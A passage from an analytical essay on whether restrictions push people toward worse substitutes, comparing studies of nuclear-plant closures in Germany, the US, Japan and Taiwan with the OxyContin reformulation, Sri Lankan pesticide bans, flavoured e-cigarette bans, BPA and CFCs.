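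The 98 per cent comes from an hourly analysis by Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), a preprint that shares two authors with the WePlanet work. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* ("nuclear exit") estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths, far fewer than the WePlanet total, and 230 million tonnes of avoidable greenhouse gases. Both works have about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they must differ in how much fossil-fuel power they attribute to the closures. At the WePlanet death rate, 5,800 deaths correspond to about 240 terawatt-hours of coal power, compared with about 785 in the WePlanet sum to 2023.

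The WePlanet report does not explain the difference. Hourly data begin only in 2015, but about 650 terawatt-hours of nuclear output would still have been lost from that year on. The hourly analysis must therefore attribute much less coal power to the closures in the years that both estimates cover. Until someone reconciles the two, the 24,000 is best read as an upper estimate, which assumes that every reactor would have kept running and that nearly all of the reactors' output would have replaced coal power.

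The estimate of 24,000 deaths also depends on using 2010 as a permanent baseline. Under the plan from around 2000, Germany would have had no reactors after 2022 even if Fukushima had never happened. About a third of the deaths fall after that year. They count toward the effect of giving up nuclear power at all, but they count toward the effect of Merkel's 2011 decision only if later governments would have kept the 2010 extension.

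### Lower than before, or lower than it would have been?

Defenders of the phase-out often point out that renewables grew enormously and that Germany now burns much less coal than in 2010. But if wind and solar output would have grown anyway, keeping the reactors running would have let it replace coal instead of nuclear power, and coal use would have fallen sooner. Similarly, the average wholesale electricity price fell from about 71 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2010 to 42 in 2017, but Jarvis and colleagues estimate that it would have been 1.80 dollars lower without the closures.

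Two studies estimate what would have happened without the shutdown by using synthetic control instead of modelling power stations. In this method, researchers compare a country with a weighted average of other countries that resembled it before the event. Renuart and Li (2025), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, did this for air pollutants and carbon dioxide. Germany's nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about 7 per cent between 2010 and 2015, but Renuart and Li conclude that the shutdown harmed the environment because emissions fell further in the synthetic Germany.

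The other study, *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, is more favourable to the German policy. It also finds that emissions from fossil fuels fell less in Germany than in the comparison group, chiefly because of coal. But the gap had closed by 2023, which the study attributes to faster growth of renewables in Germany. On this evidence, Germany's energy policy as a whole did no worse than its neighbours' in the end.

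However, that comparison covers whole policies, so it can't separate the effect of the closures from that of the subsidies for wind and solar power. A Germany with both the subsidies and the reactors might have done better than either the real Germany or the comparison countries. Catching up in 2023 also doesn't undo the pollution that people breathed in 2012. And if the comparison countries burned more coal and gas to supply Germany, the closures raised their emissions too, which makes the German gap look smaller than it was.

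The best reply is that Germany never had the political option of keeping nuclear power and expanding renewables as much as it did. The same movement opposed nuclear power and supported renewables, and after Fukushima the government raised its target for the renewable share of electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 per cent. If the closures helped to bring about the wind farms, the wind farms count as a benefit of the closures. That effect would have to be political, since the owners of German wind and solar plants received guaranteed prices whether or not reactors closed.

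Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that without the closures, renewable output would have been 30 terawatt-hours lower by 2017, about the size of the change in the target. Under that assumption, their estimate of deaths from air pollution fell from about 1,100 a year to about 960, and the cost of those deaths fell from 8.7 to 7.6 billion dollars a year. To offset all the deaths, the closures would have had to add about as much renewable power as the nuclear power they removed, an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year from the start. I know of no estimate close to that, but nobody has measured the political effect directly.

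The nuclear closures could also have delayed the end of coal for political reasons. In 2014 Sigmar Gabriel, the minister in charge of the energy transition, told Sweden's prime minister that Germany could not give up nuclear power and coal at the same time. If ministers believed this, a model that assumes the same coal plants would have been open without the nuclear closures will miss some of the harm.

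The working paper's death count leaves out pollution from foreign plants that replaced some of Germany's nuclear power. Germany exported more electricity than it imported throughout the period, and its net exports rose from 3.5 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 33.5 in 2017. In the model, they would have been even higher if the reactors had stayed open. The 10.2 terawatt-hours of extra "imports" are largely electricity that Germany would otherwise have sold, and its neighbours had to generate it themselves. That generation caused about 250 more deaths a year, at Our World in Data's rate, if it all came from coal stations, and almost none if it came from French reactors.

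Europe caps total carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and heavy industry, so cuts elsewhere may have offset part of the German increase. The cap doesn't cover soot or sulphur dioxide, so it gives little reason to think the deaths were offset too.

### Germany in 2025 and 2026

Renewables supplied about 60 per cent of German electricity in 2024, and the government wants at least 80 per cent by 2030. Germany is phasing out coal power, which the law allows until 2038 at the latest. Lignite and hard coal each still provided around 7 per cent of the country's primary energy in 2025, a measure that also covers transport, heating and industry. As of 2026 Germany has no active plans to restart or replace its reactors, and restarts become less likely as dismantling continues.

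The yearly harm from the missing reactors should therefore shrink as the coal stations close. At the WePlanet death rates, replacing 98 per cent of 133 terawatt-hours with coal would cause about 3,200 deaths a year, while replacing all 133 with gas would cause about 370.

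## Did nuclear closures in other countries have the same effect?

Reactor closures in the United States, Japan and Taiwan also led power companies to burn more fossil fuel, but the harm differed greatly from place to place. Tennessee replaced nuclear power with coal, and babies near the coal stations were born smaller. California replaced it with gas, which pollutes far less. Japan did not have enough spare power stations of any kind, and the best-known estimates of deaths there are of people who died because they used less heating and air conditioning.

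### Tennessee in 1985

After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American regulators inspected reactors more strictly. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the federal government, shut down its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear stations over safety concerns, and both stayed closed for several years. The economist Edson Severnini studied the effects of the shutdowns in a 2014 working paper, *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, which became an article in *Nature Energy* in 2017.

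Coal stations in the same region replaced almost all of the lost output, as climatechange.ie reported, so the diversion ratio for coal was close to 100 per cent. Coal generation rose sharply in some places and little in others, which allowed Severnini to compare them. The Paradise plant in Kentucky provided almost a quarter of the extra coal power. In the 18 months after the shutdown, the concentration of particles in the air around the plant rose by 27 per cent.

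Average birth weight fell by about 134 grams, according to Digital Journal, and by 5.4 per cent in the counties with the most coal pollution. Severnini adjusted for characteristics of the child, the mother and the county, but the fall is still surprisingly large. Smoking throughout pregnancy lowers birth weight by roughly 200 grams, and a moderate rise in outdoor pollution seems unlikely to have more than half that effect. The most affected group, families near a few power stations, is also small, so anything else that changed there in 1985 could distort the result.

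The evidence that coal replaced nuclear power is much stronger than the evidence for the estimated effect on babies. The evidence on coal comes from records of how much each station generated, and the TVA had few stations besides its coal plants whose output it could raise.

### California in 2012

The San Onofre nuclear station, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, shut down in January 2012 after a worn tube leaked, and never restarted. It had generated about 16 terawatt-hours a year. Because the closure was sudden, nobody had built anything to replace the station, which makes this a good test of how an existing grid responds to losing a nuclear plant.

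California had less hydropower in 2012 than in the wet year before, so gas stations would have generated more power even with San Onofre open. Davis and Hausman (2016), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, accounted for this by comparing how much each group of power stations produced before and after the closure at the same level of demand on them. Jarvis and colleagues later used a similar comparison for the first year of the German closures.

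Gas-fired power stations in California replaced most of the power lost when San Onofre closed, and the cost of generating electricity from gas rose by 350 million dollars in twelve months. Costs rose partly because San Onofre had supplied a crowded part of the grid. When the power lines could not bring in enough cheap electricity from elsewhere, more expensive stations nearby had to run instead. Davis and Hausman warn that this bottleneck could have let some station owners push up prices.

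The study measured costs rather than health. At Our World in Data's rates, replacing 16 terawatt-hours with gas would cause roughly 45 deaths a year, compared with roughly 390 for coal. California's death toll is probably lower than 45, since its gas-fired power plants have strict pollution controls. The study also covers only the first year, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap California's later growth in solar power would have filled.

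### Japan and the danger of using less

Reactors supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident, and by May 2012 all of them were off. Power companies brought old fossil-fuel stations back into use, but the earthquake and tsunami had damaged some of those too. Apart from planned blackouts around Tokyo just after the earthquake, the country avoided large blackouts, mainly because people and companies used less power.

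In the earlier example of a closed reactor, lower demand made up for a tenth of the lost electricity and harmed nobody. But studies of Japan suggest that using less electricity can be as dangerous as burning coal.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, attributed the harm to higher electricity prices. Imported fuel cost more than running the reactors, so prices rose, especially in regions that had depended on nuclear power. Households there used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. The study found no similar effect of prices on deaths from heat.

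A 2019 draft estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large Japanese cities, which had 28 per cent of the country's population. If the rest of Japan reacted the same way, the national total was about 4,600, or a little over 1,100 a year.

The draft also concluded that the higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident, a claim missing from the abstract of the published article. This was the weakest part of its argument. It compared its estimate of 1,280 deaths from higher prices with 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation, but later counts of the evacuation deaths are much higher, and Our World in Data uses 2,314. More importantly, switching off the other reactors could only prevent deaths from accidents they might have had later, so the comparison should be with those deaths. At 2,314 deaths per accident, Japan would have needed another Fukushima about every two years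 for the shutdown to prevent as many deaths as the higher prices caused. That is far beyond any serious estimate, even in a country with so many earthquakes, so the draft's broader point is probably still right.

The main published criticism is that higher prices explain only a small part of the fall in electricity use. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) calculates that part at 10 to 30 per cent. Prices rose by only 5 or 6 per cent a year, because the government feared public anger. Most of the saving came from official campaigns, social pressure and fear of blackouts. Some of it was compulsory. *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan* describes an order to large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak consumption by 15 per cent in the summer of 2011.

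The campaigns concentrated on air conditioning, which accounted for nearly half of household electricity use in summer. The government told people to use fans where possible and otherwise to set their air conditioners to 28°C. In Tokyo and the north-east, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

Official electricity-saving targets varied by region and year, which let He and Tanaka estimate their effects. In 2011 the target was 15 per cent in the Tokyo region, while the Okinawa islands, which have no nuclear power, had no target. Most other regions received targets in 2012. Each additional percentage point in a region's target was associated with a 0.84-point fall in its summer electricity use. He and Tanaka found that extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher, mostly in summer, and estimated that the campaigns led to 7,710 early deaths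 a year.

If that estimate is right, using less electricity caused about as many deaths as replacing all the lost nuclear power with coal would have. Japan's reactors had generated roughly 280 terawatt-hours a year, so the estimate amounts to about 27 deaths per terawatt-hour lost. The rate for coal is about 25, according to Our World in Data.

The number is open to doubt, though. Japan has only ten power regions, and the ones with high targets in 2011 included those that the earthquake had hit hardest. Some of the saving would have been necessary even if the government had let the undamaged reactors run. *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) also reached a very different result. It compared the link between heat and deaths before and after the earthquake, using data from 2008 to 2012, and found that heat killed fewer people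 afterwards in the prefectures that had cut their electricity use most. People may have taken other precautions, such as drinking more water and checking on elderly neighbours. He and Tanaka cover a longer period and make better use of the differences between regions, but the question is not settled, because the two methods give opposite results.

The evidence on cold is more consistent. He and Tanaka cite separate research showing that cheap heating reduces winter deaths in the United States, which fits the findings of Neidell and colleagues. The two Japanese totals should not be added, because the campaigns and the price rises happened at the same time and He and Tanaka aimed to measure the overall effect. Neither total includes deaths from smoke from the fossil-fuel stations that replaced most of the nuclear power.

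### Closing every American reactor in a computer model

No country as large as the United States has closed all its reactors at once. Lyssa Freese, Noelle Selin and colleagues simulated what would happen if the United States did, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) summarised their research in *Shutting down nuclear power could increase air pollution* (2023). At the time, 92 reactors supplied nearly 20 per cent of the country's electricity.

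The simulation has two main parts. The first models every power station in the country, which is divided into 64 regions. For each hour of a year, it meets demand by running the cheapest available stations first. Removing the reactors forces more expensive stations to run, and the model calculates the extra emissions. The second part models how the pollution spreads and reacts in the atmosphere. The researchers combined the resulting pollution maps with population data to estimate how many people would die early.

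They found 5,200 additional deaths from air pollution in a year, mostly in the east, where most of the reactors are. That is six to seven deaths per terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power, above the European rate for gas and well below the rate for coal, as expected if gas replaced most of the nuclear power. Black Americans had the highest exposure because they disproportionately live near fossil-fuel stations. People who live near reactors would gain most from the end of accident risk, so this is another case in which a restriction moves danger from one group to another.

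The extra carbon dioxide would kill many more people, but over a century and with much greater uncertainty. MIT estimates 160,000 deaths.

Even the estimate for air pollution changed considerably. An earlier version of the paper, *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, put it at 9,200 deaths a year, almost 80 per cent more than the published figure. It also tested closing coal stations along with the reactors, which increased the use of another dangerous substitute, old gas and oil stations, some of them very dirty. Harm from fine particles was greater than when only the reactors closed, although harm from ozone and climate change was smaller.

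When the researchers added the wind and solar power they expected by 2030, the number of extra deaths fell from 5,200 to 260. This often-quoted result, as MIT describes it, compares a future grid with more renewables and no reactors to a grid like today's with reactors. It shows that a cleaner grid could lose its reactors and still have almost the same air quality as today. As in Germany, closing the reactors does more harm than this comparison suggests, because the new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal and gas instead.

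Because Freese and colleagues simulated the closures, they could hold everything else constant, so a dry year like California's in 2012 could not distort the result. They could also study a larger closure than anyone has observed. But the simulated grid can respond only in ways the modellers allowed. Nobody builds a new power station or uses less electricity when prices rise, and all the reactors close on the same day, whereas real governments would probably spread the closures over many years. Dividing 5,200 deaths by 92 reactors also gives a poor estimate of the harm from closing one, because the best of the idle stations could replace the first reactor, while closing the last would leave the grid dependent on the oldest and dirtiest.

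### Taiwan's last reactor

Taiwan shut down its last reactor, the second unit at the Maanshan station, on 17 May 2025, when its 40-year licence expired. Nuclear power had supplied about half of the island's electricity in the mid-1980s, but this reactor provided only around 3 per cent by the time it closed.

Gas replaced the reactor, as the government had planned. New gas-fired units with several times the reactor's capacity were due to open in the same year. Gas supplied about 42 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 and nearly half in 2025, while coal's share fell from about 39 per cent to a little over a third.

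The reactor could generate about 7.5 terawatt-hours a year. If it had kept running, Taiwan could have burned less gas or less coal. At the European rates, its closure causes about 20 deaths a year if gas replaced that electricity, or about 185 if coal did. Which estimate applies depends on which power stations Taiwan's grid operator would have run less, and we can't tell that from a table of annual shares.

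Many Taiwanese worry more about a different countervailing risk, that a Chinese blockade could quickly cause blackouts. The island imports nearly all its gas by ship and stores only enough for about eleven days, while a reactor can run for more than a year on the fuel already inside it. In August 2025, about three quarters of voters in a referendum supported restarting Maanshan, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

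### Did resistance to nuclear power cost millions of lives?

Some estimates cover the whole world over several decades and are far larger than those for any single closure. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Peter Lang argued in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths by 2015 if its early growth had continued.

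Kharecha and Hansen assumed that without nuclear power, countries would have generated the same electricity from fossil fuels, nearly all of it from coal. This is visible in their results. The world's reactors produced about 63,000 terawatt-hours in that period, and the 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that the two scientists say this avoided come to about a million tonnes per terawatt-hour, roughly what a coal station emits. Other assumptions lead to very different totals, even with the same death rates, here those from Our World in Data:

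| What would have replaced 63,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear power | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Coal only | 1,550,000 |
| Half coal, half gas | 860,000 |
| A third each from coal, gas and lower demand | 580,000, if using less harms nobody |
| Gas only | 180,000 |

Coal is a reasonable guess for much of that period. Gas was scarce or expensive in many countries, and wind and solar power hardly existed. But France and Japan built reactors largely to avoid importing oil, and without them they might have built more hydropower, imported more gas or used less electricity. Kharecha and Hansen forecast that nuclear power would prevent between 420,000 and 7 million further deaths by the middle of this century, depending mainly on whether it replaced gas or coal.

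This total is also an estimate of what nuclear power achieved, not of the harm its opponents caused. Blaming opponents for deaths requires an estimate of how many reactors they stopped, and Lang attempts something close to that in his article. He observed that the cost of building reactors fell quickly until the late 1960s, then rose, and that construction later stalled. He projected the early trends forward to 2015. In that scenario, reactors cost about a tenth of what they do now and replace between 69,000 and 186,000 terawatt-hours of coal and gas power.

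Lang's argument depends mostly on the projection. Few technologies keep up their earliest rate of improvement for half a century, and American manufacturers sold some of the first large reactors at a loss, so the low prices were partly a sales tactic. Protest and stricter rules contributed to the later slowdown, but so did high interest rates and the sharp fall in electricity demand growth after the 1973 oil crisis. Lang's death rates are also high, since his upper total implies about 51 deaths per terawatt-hour. At the rate from Our World in Data, the same electricity would have caused about 4.6 million deaths even if all of it had come from coal.

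These totals are weaker evidence than the studies of Tennessee or San Onofre, where researchers could see which power stations produced more power after a particular reactor stopped. Still, Lang was right to ask about something that short studies of single closures miss. They start with the power stations that already exist, so they cannot count a coal station that a utility built in the 1970s because it had given up on a reactor, and that might run for fifty years. Such stations could well have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths or more, but there is no good way to get from that possibility to a figure like 9.5 million.

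### Why spare capacity matters most

Grid operators normally run the cheapest stations first. Wind and solar farms cost almost nothing to run, so they usually produce all they can whether or not a reactor closes. The immediate replacement has to come from stations that were idle or running below their limit, and these mostly burn coal, gas or oil. Which of them are used first depends on fuel prices and on whether power lines can carry their electricity to where people need it.

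In 1985 the TVA had spare coal plants. California had almost no coal plants in 2012, but it had plenty of gas-fired plants, and American gas was unusually cheap that year. German companies had idle hard-coal plants and cheap coal. Japan lost so much capacity at once that its spare plants could not make up for it, and households and factories had to use less electricity.

An energy ministry can therefore predict much of the harm before it closes a reactor by checking which power stations have room to produce more. It can also reduce that harm by building cleaner capacity first, but only if that capacity would not have been built anyway. Older results are a poor guide to new closures because the stations available to replace the lost output change over time. Coal supplied more than half of American electricity when the Tennessee reactors stopped and now supplies about a sixth, so a similar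 closure today would probably be covered by much more gas and much less coal than it was then.

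## How often do bans on other products lead to worse substitutes?

Nobody knows how often bans lead to worse substitutes, because nobody has followed a representative sample of restrictions to see what people used instead. The best-studied cases had different results. When the maker of a widely misused American painkiller made its pills harder to abuse, heroin deaths rose and total overdose deaths did not fall. When Sri Lanka banned its most toxic pesticides, the suicide rate halved within about ten years.

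### OxyContin and heroin

In 1996 Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Each pill released its dose slowly over twelve hours, but people who crushed it could get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and sold only a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who took it as prescribed lost nothing. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014, according to a national survey.

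Over the same four years, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after hardly changing for a decade. The timing suggests a link to the new pill, but states were also tightening their rules on prescribing. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compares states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before 2010, heroin deaths were almost the same in both groups and followed the same trend. Afterwards, they rose much faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been common. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which counts against the idea that a wider crackdown on opioids caused it. Applied to the whole country, the estimate implies that the new pill caused up to 80 per cent of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

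Monthly data support this. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used a statistical test to find the month when each trend changed. Oxycodone use stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. They found no similar downturn at that time in any of the seven other prescription opioids they checked.

Neither team found that the new pill reduced total deaths in its first few years. Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death replaced each prescription opioid death the new pill prevented. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for all overdoses point to a small increase, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect or a modest fall. Diversion to heroin was close to the break-even point described earlier.

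Even a small amount of switching from OxyContin to heroin may have been enough to produce this result, because heroin is deadlier. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin, or about 23 per cent of the whole sample. Only 3 per cent said they had stopped abusing drugs. The sample is small and came from treatment programmes, so the national figures could be quite different.

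A restriction that has no net benefit at first could still have one later if fewer people start misusing the drug. Penn LDI's *Opioid Epidemic*, a policy summary from the University of Pennsylvania, raised this possibility. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) used the same comparison between states and found no such benefit in data up to 2017. It estimated that the new pill had raised the overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017. The 2017 increase equals about 38,000 deaths, more than half of all American overdose deaths that year.

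Powell and Pacula argue that the switch to heroin enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers then began adding fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid that is cheap to make. Fentanyl deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been common, although the rise began only in 2013. Cocaine deaths followed the same pattern only when they also involved synthetic opioids. Some of the victims may never have used OxyContin, so the diversion ratio would not include them.

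The estimate of 38,000 deaths is much less certain than the direction of the effect. A typical difference between states in earlier OxyContin misuse corresponds to a difference of 4.7 deaths per 100,000 in 2017. To get a national total, Powell and Pacula had to extend that relationship to a hypothetical country with no exposure to the change, a difference about two and a half times the typical one. They acknowledge that this may take the data too far. Fentanyl also reached different regions at different times for reasons unrelated to the change, such as the kind of heroin that local dealers already sold.

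*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) argues that focusing on OxyContin and heroin leaves out an important step. It found that many people first moved to Opana ER, another strong slow-release painkiller that was still easy to crush. By January 2012, its growth had offset about 41 per cent of the decline in OxyContin. The next month Opana ER's maker introduced a crush-resistant version, and a second wave of people turned to heroin. Graham and colleagues estimate that without Opana ER as an intermediate step, heroin deaths might have grown by up to a third less between 2009 and 2016.

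Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, go further and conclude from detailed sales records that users moved to generic oxycodone and that the new pill had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths. When they leave generic oxycodone out of their analysis, they get the same result as the earlier studies. This is a serious objection, because generic oxycodone had a much larger market than OxyContin in many places, and states where OxyContin use was high could easily have had high generic use too. Alpert and colleagues' control for general painkiller misuse only partly answers this objection.

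West Virginia, which had some of the highest overdose rates in the country, offers a partial test. Most of the opioid pills that reached the state were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, found that the state's shift to illegal opioids fits the peak in total pill shipments in the third quarter of 2011 better than it fits the OxyContin change a year earlier. The fit is only modestly better, however, and the study measures each drug's share of opioid deaths, so a fall in prescription deaths raises the share from illegal drugs even if the number of those deaths stays the same.

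These critics disagree with Alpert and Evans mainly about which loss of supply sent people to heroin. Zhang and Guth call generic oxycodone the driving factor in the move to heroin, and Lundstrom and colleagues link the change to shrinking prescription supplies. There is therefore stronger evidence that people moved from scarcer legal opioids to deadlier illegal ones than that one company's new pill caused most of the movement.

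### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In 1995 Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates, 47 per 100,000 people, and many of the deaths involved pesticides. The government banned the most toxic class of pesticides that year and another dangerous product in 1998. By 2005 the suicide rate had halved, even though other methods were still available. Gunnell and colleagues (2007), in *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka*, counted 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. Changes in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war did not seem to explain the fall.

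A comparison of one country before and after a law can't rule out every other cause, and hospitals were also getting better at treating poisoning. But Sri Lanka restricted more pesticides between 2008 and 2011, which let researchers test the effect again. According to *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe and colleagues, 2017), the total suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015. Suicides involving pesticides fell by 4.3 per 100,000, while all others rose by 0.2. If the bans caused all of that rise, it offset about 5 per cent of the fall in pesticide suicides. Suicides were already declining before the second round of bans, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

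The figure is low partly because suicidal crises are often short, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. Farmers still needed pesticides, and they bought less toxic ones. In 2008, Manuweera and colleagues examined farm output and found no sign that the bans had reduced it.

### Flavoured e-cigarettes and cigarettes

E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, without burning tobacco. Several American states and many cities have banned sales of flavoured versions, such as fruit or mint, because teenagers like them. The same shops sell cigarettes, which deliver the same drug and are much more harmful.

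In 2021 the health economist Abigail Friedman reported that smoking had risen among high-school students in San Francisco after the city banned flavoured tobacco products. In the 2019 data, 6.2 per cent of them were recent smokers, compared with 2.8 per cent in other school districts with previously similar trends. Critics, among them Liu and colleagues (2022), pointed out that San Francisco's "2019" survey took place in late 2018, before the city began enforcing the ban. The result may still reflect shops that stopped selling flavoured products early, but it is weak evidence about the effect of an enforced ban.

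Later studies cover more places. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) used survey answers from about 240,000 Americans aged 18 to 29. After states restricted flavours, daily vaping was 3.6 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in other states, and daily smoking was 2.2 points higher. If all the extra smokers would otherwise have vaped, the diversion ratio (the rise in smoking as a share of the fall in vaping) was about 61 per cent.

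Whether that makes the bans harmful depends on how dangerous vaping is. Public Health England, then a government agency, estimated in 2015 that vaping does about 5 per cent as much harm as smoking, which would put the break-even diversion ratio at 5 per cent. That estimate relied on the judgement of a small panel of experts, and vaping is too new for anyone to have measured its effects over fifty years. But even if vaping is half as harmful as smoking, the break-even ratio is only 50 per cent, so a ratio near 61 per cent for young adults means that the bans do more harm than good. The 61 per cent figure could be well off, though, because it comes from dividing one uncertain estimate by another.

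In 2024, two other research teams reached similar conclusions about young adults. Saffer and colleagues found that statewide bans reduced vaping in this group by about two percentage points and increased smoking. Cotti and colleagues found the clearest increase in smoking among people aged 18 to 20. The evidence is less clear for school students, the group the laws mainly aim to protect. Cotti and colleagues estimated that the restrictions cut frequent vaping among students by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Saffer and colleagues saw hints of more smoking among students, but smoking trends differed between the states before the bans, so the comparison is unreliable. A teenager who never starts vaping also avoids years of nicotine addiction, a benefit that surveys a year or two later cannot measure.

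Sales records also suggest a large switch to cigarettes. Friedman, Liber and colleagues found that shops sold about 15 extra cigarettes for every small pod of e-cigarette liquid they didn't sell because of flavour restrictions. Juul, once the leading American brand, used to describe one pod as roughly equal to a pack of 20 cigarettes.

Massachusetts passed a broader law, which also covered menthol cigarettes from June 2020. According to Asare and colleagues (2022), four-week sales of menthol cigarettes fell by about 372 packs per 1,000 people relative to other states, while sales of non-menthol cigarettes rose by about 120. About a third of the lost menthol sales therefore moved to non-menthol cigarettes, which are about equally dangerous. Some smokers surely bought menthols in New Hampshire, where they remained legal, so smoking fell by less than sales inside Massachusetts did.

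### Bisphenol A and ozone-destroying chemicals

When a government bans an ingredient, manufacturers usually choose the substitute, and consumers may not notice the change. Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics, can linings and receipt paper, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Canada, the European Union and the United States stopped its use in baby bottles between 2010 and 2012, and many companies began to advertise other products as "BPA-free".

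Some of those products contained bisphenol S or bisphenol F (BPS and BPF), which have nearly the same structure as BPA and serve the same purpose. The EU limited BPA in receipt paper from January 2020, and the European Chemicals Agency found that the use of BPS there almost doubled in the year before. In American urine samples from 2013–14, Lehmler and colleagues detected BPS in 89 per cent of people and BPF in 67 per cent, although typical levels were about a third of those for BPA.

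In *Bisphenol S and F* (2015), Rochester and Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory studies of BPS and BPF, two substitutes for BPA. On average, BPF was about as potent as BPA in imitating oestrogen and BPS about a third as potent, though results varied widely between tests. Harm also depends on how much of a chemical the body absorbs in active form. Gayrard and colleagues (2020) gave BPS and BPA to piglets by mouth and found that 57 per cent of the BPS reached the bloodstream in active form, compared with half a per cent of the BPA. BPS could therefore be more dangerous than BPA when people swallow it, despite being less potent.

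This is a clear case of companies moving to a close substitute, but nobody has shown that the switch made people sicker. Even the harm from BPA at ordinary exposures is disputed. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000, while American regulators still consider the approved uses safe. When the EU banned BPA from materials that touch food in 2024, it included other bisphenols that it classifies as hazardous, which makes a similar swap harder.

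Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) also had closely related substitutes, but the result was much better. CFCs, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out. Industry moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do much less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. Some users stopped using this family of chemicals altogether. Most spray cans now use propellants such as butane, and electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040.

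HFCs, however, are powerful greenhouse gases. As demand for air conditioning grew, scientists estimated that unchecked HFC emissions could add 0.3 to 0.5°C to global warming by 2100. Phasing out CFCs still reduced warming overall, though critics sometimes present it as a ban that backfired. CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and a kilogram of the most common refrigerant CFC warms the planet roughly seven times as much over a century as a kilogram of the HFC that replaced it in cars and refrigerators. By 2010 the phase-out was preventing the equivalent of about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, several times the annual cut that rich countries had promised under the Kyoto Protocol.

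HFCs are therefore more harmful than the best alternative refrigerants, such as ammonia or carbon dioxide, but not more harmful than what the world would have used without the treaty. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFC use by more than 80 per cent over about thirty years. Some of the newest replacements break down into a long-lasting acid that collects in water, so the treaty's members may have to revise its list of restricted chemicals again.

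### Why a list of cases cannot show how common the problem is

The longest argument about how often bans lead to worse substitutes took place in the *Journal of Risk Research*. In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner (2008) reviewed many cases that other writers had described as trading one risk for another. Some came from Graham and Wiener's book, including fuel-economy standards, chlorine in drinking water and the recycling of lead. For each case, they asked why the regulator had acted, why a new risk had appeared, how anyone could have avoided it and whether the case was a good example of such a trade.

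They concluded that only a small number were real trade-offs. In some cases, the new risk did not exist or never materialised. In many others, a safer alternative was available when the decision was made, and regulators could have found it by searching for alternatives, assessing side effects or consulting more of the people involved. They argued that the danger of side effects is therefore no reason to reject the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before proof is complete.

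Graham and Wiener answered in the same issue with *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs: a comment* (2008). Hansen and Tickner responded with *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (2008), and Graham and Wiener closed the exchange with a rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008). This did not settle the matter, and in *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2016) Lofstedt and Schlag again described such trade-offs as abundant, with limits on logging to protect the spotted owl as an example.

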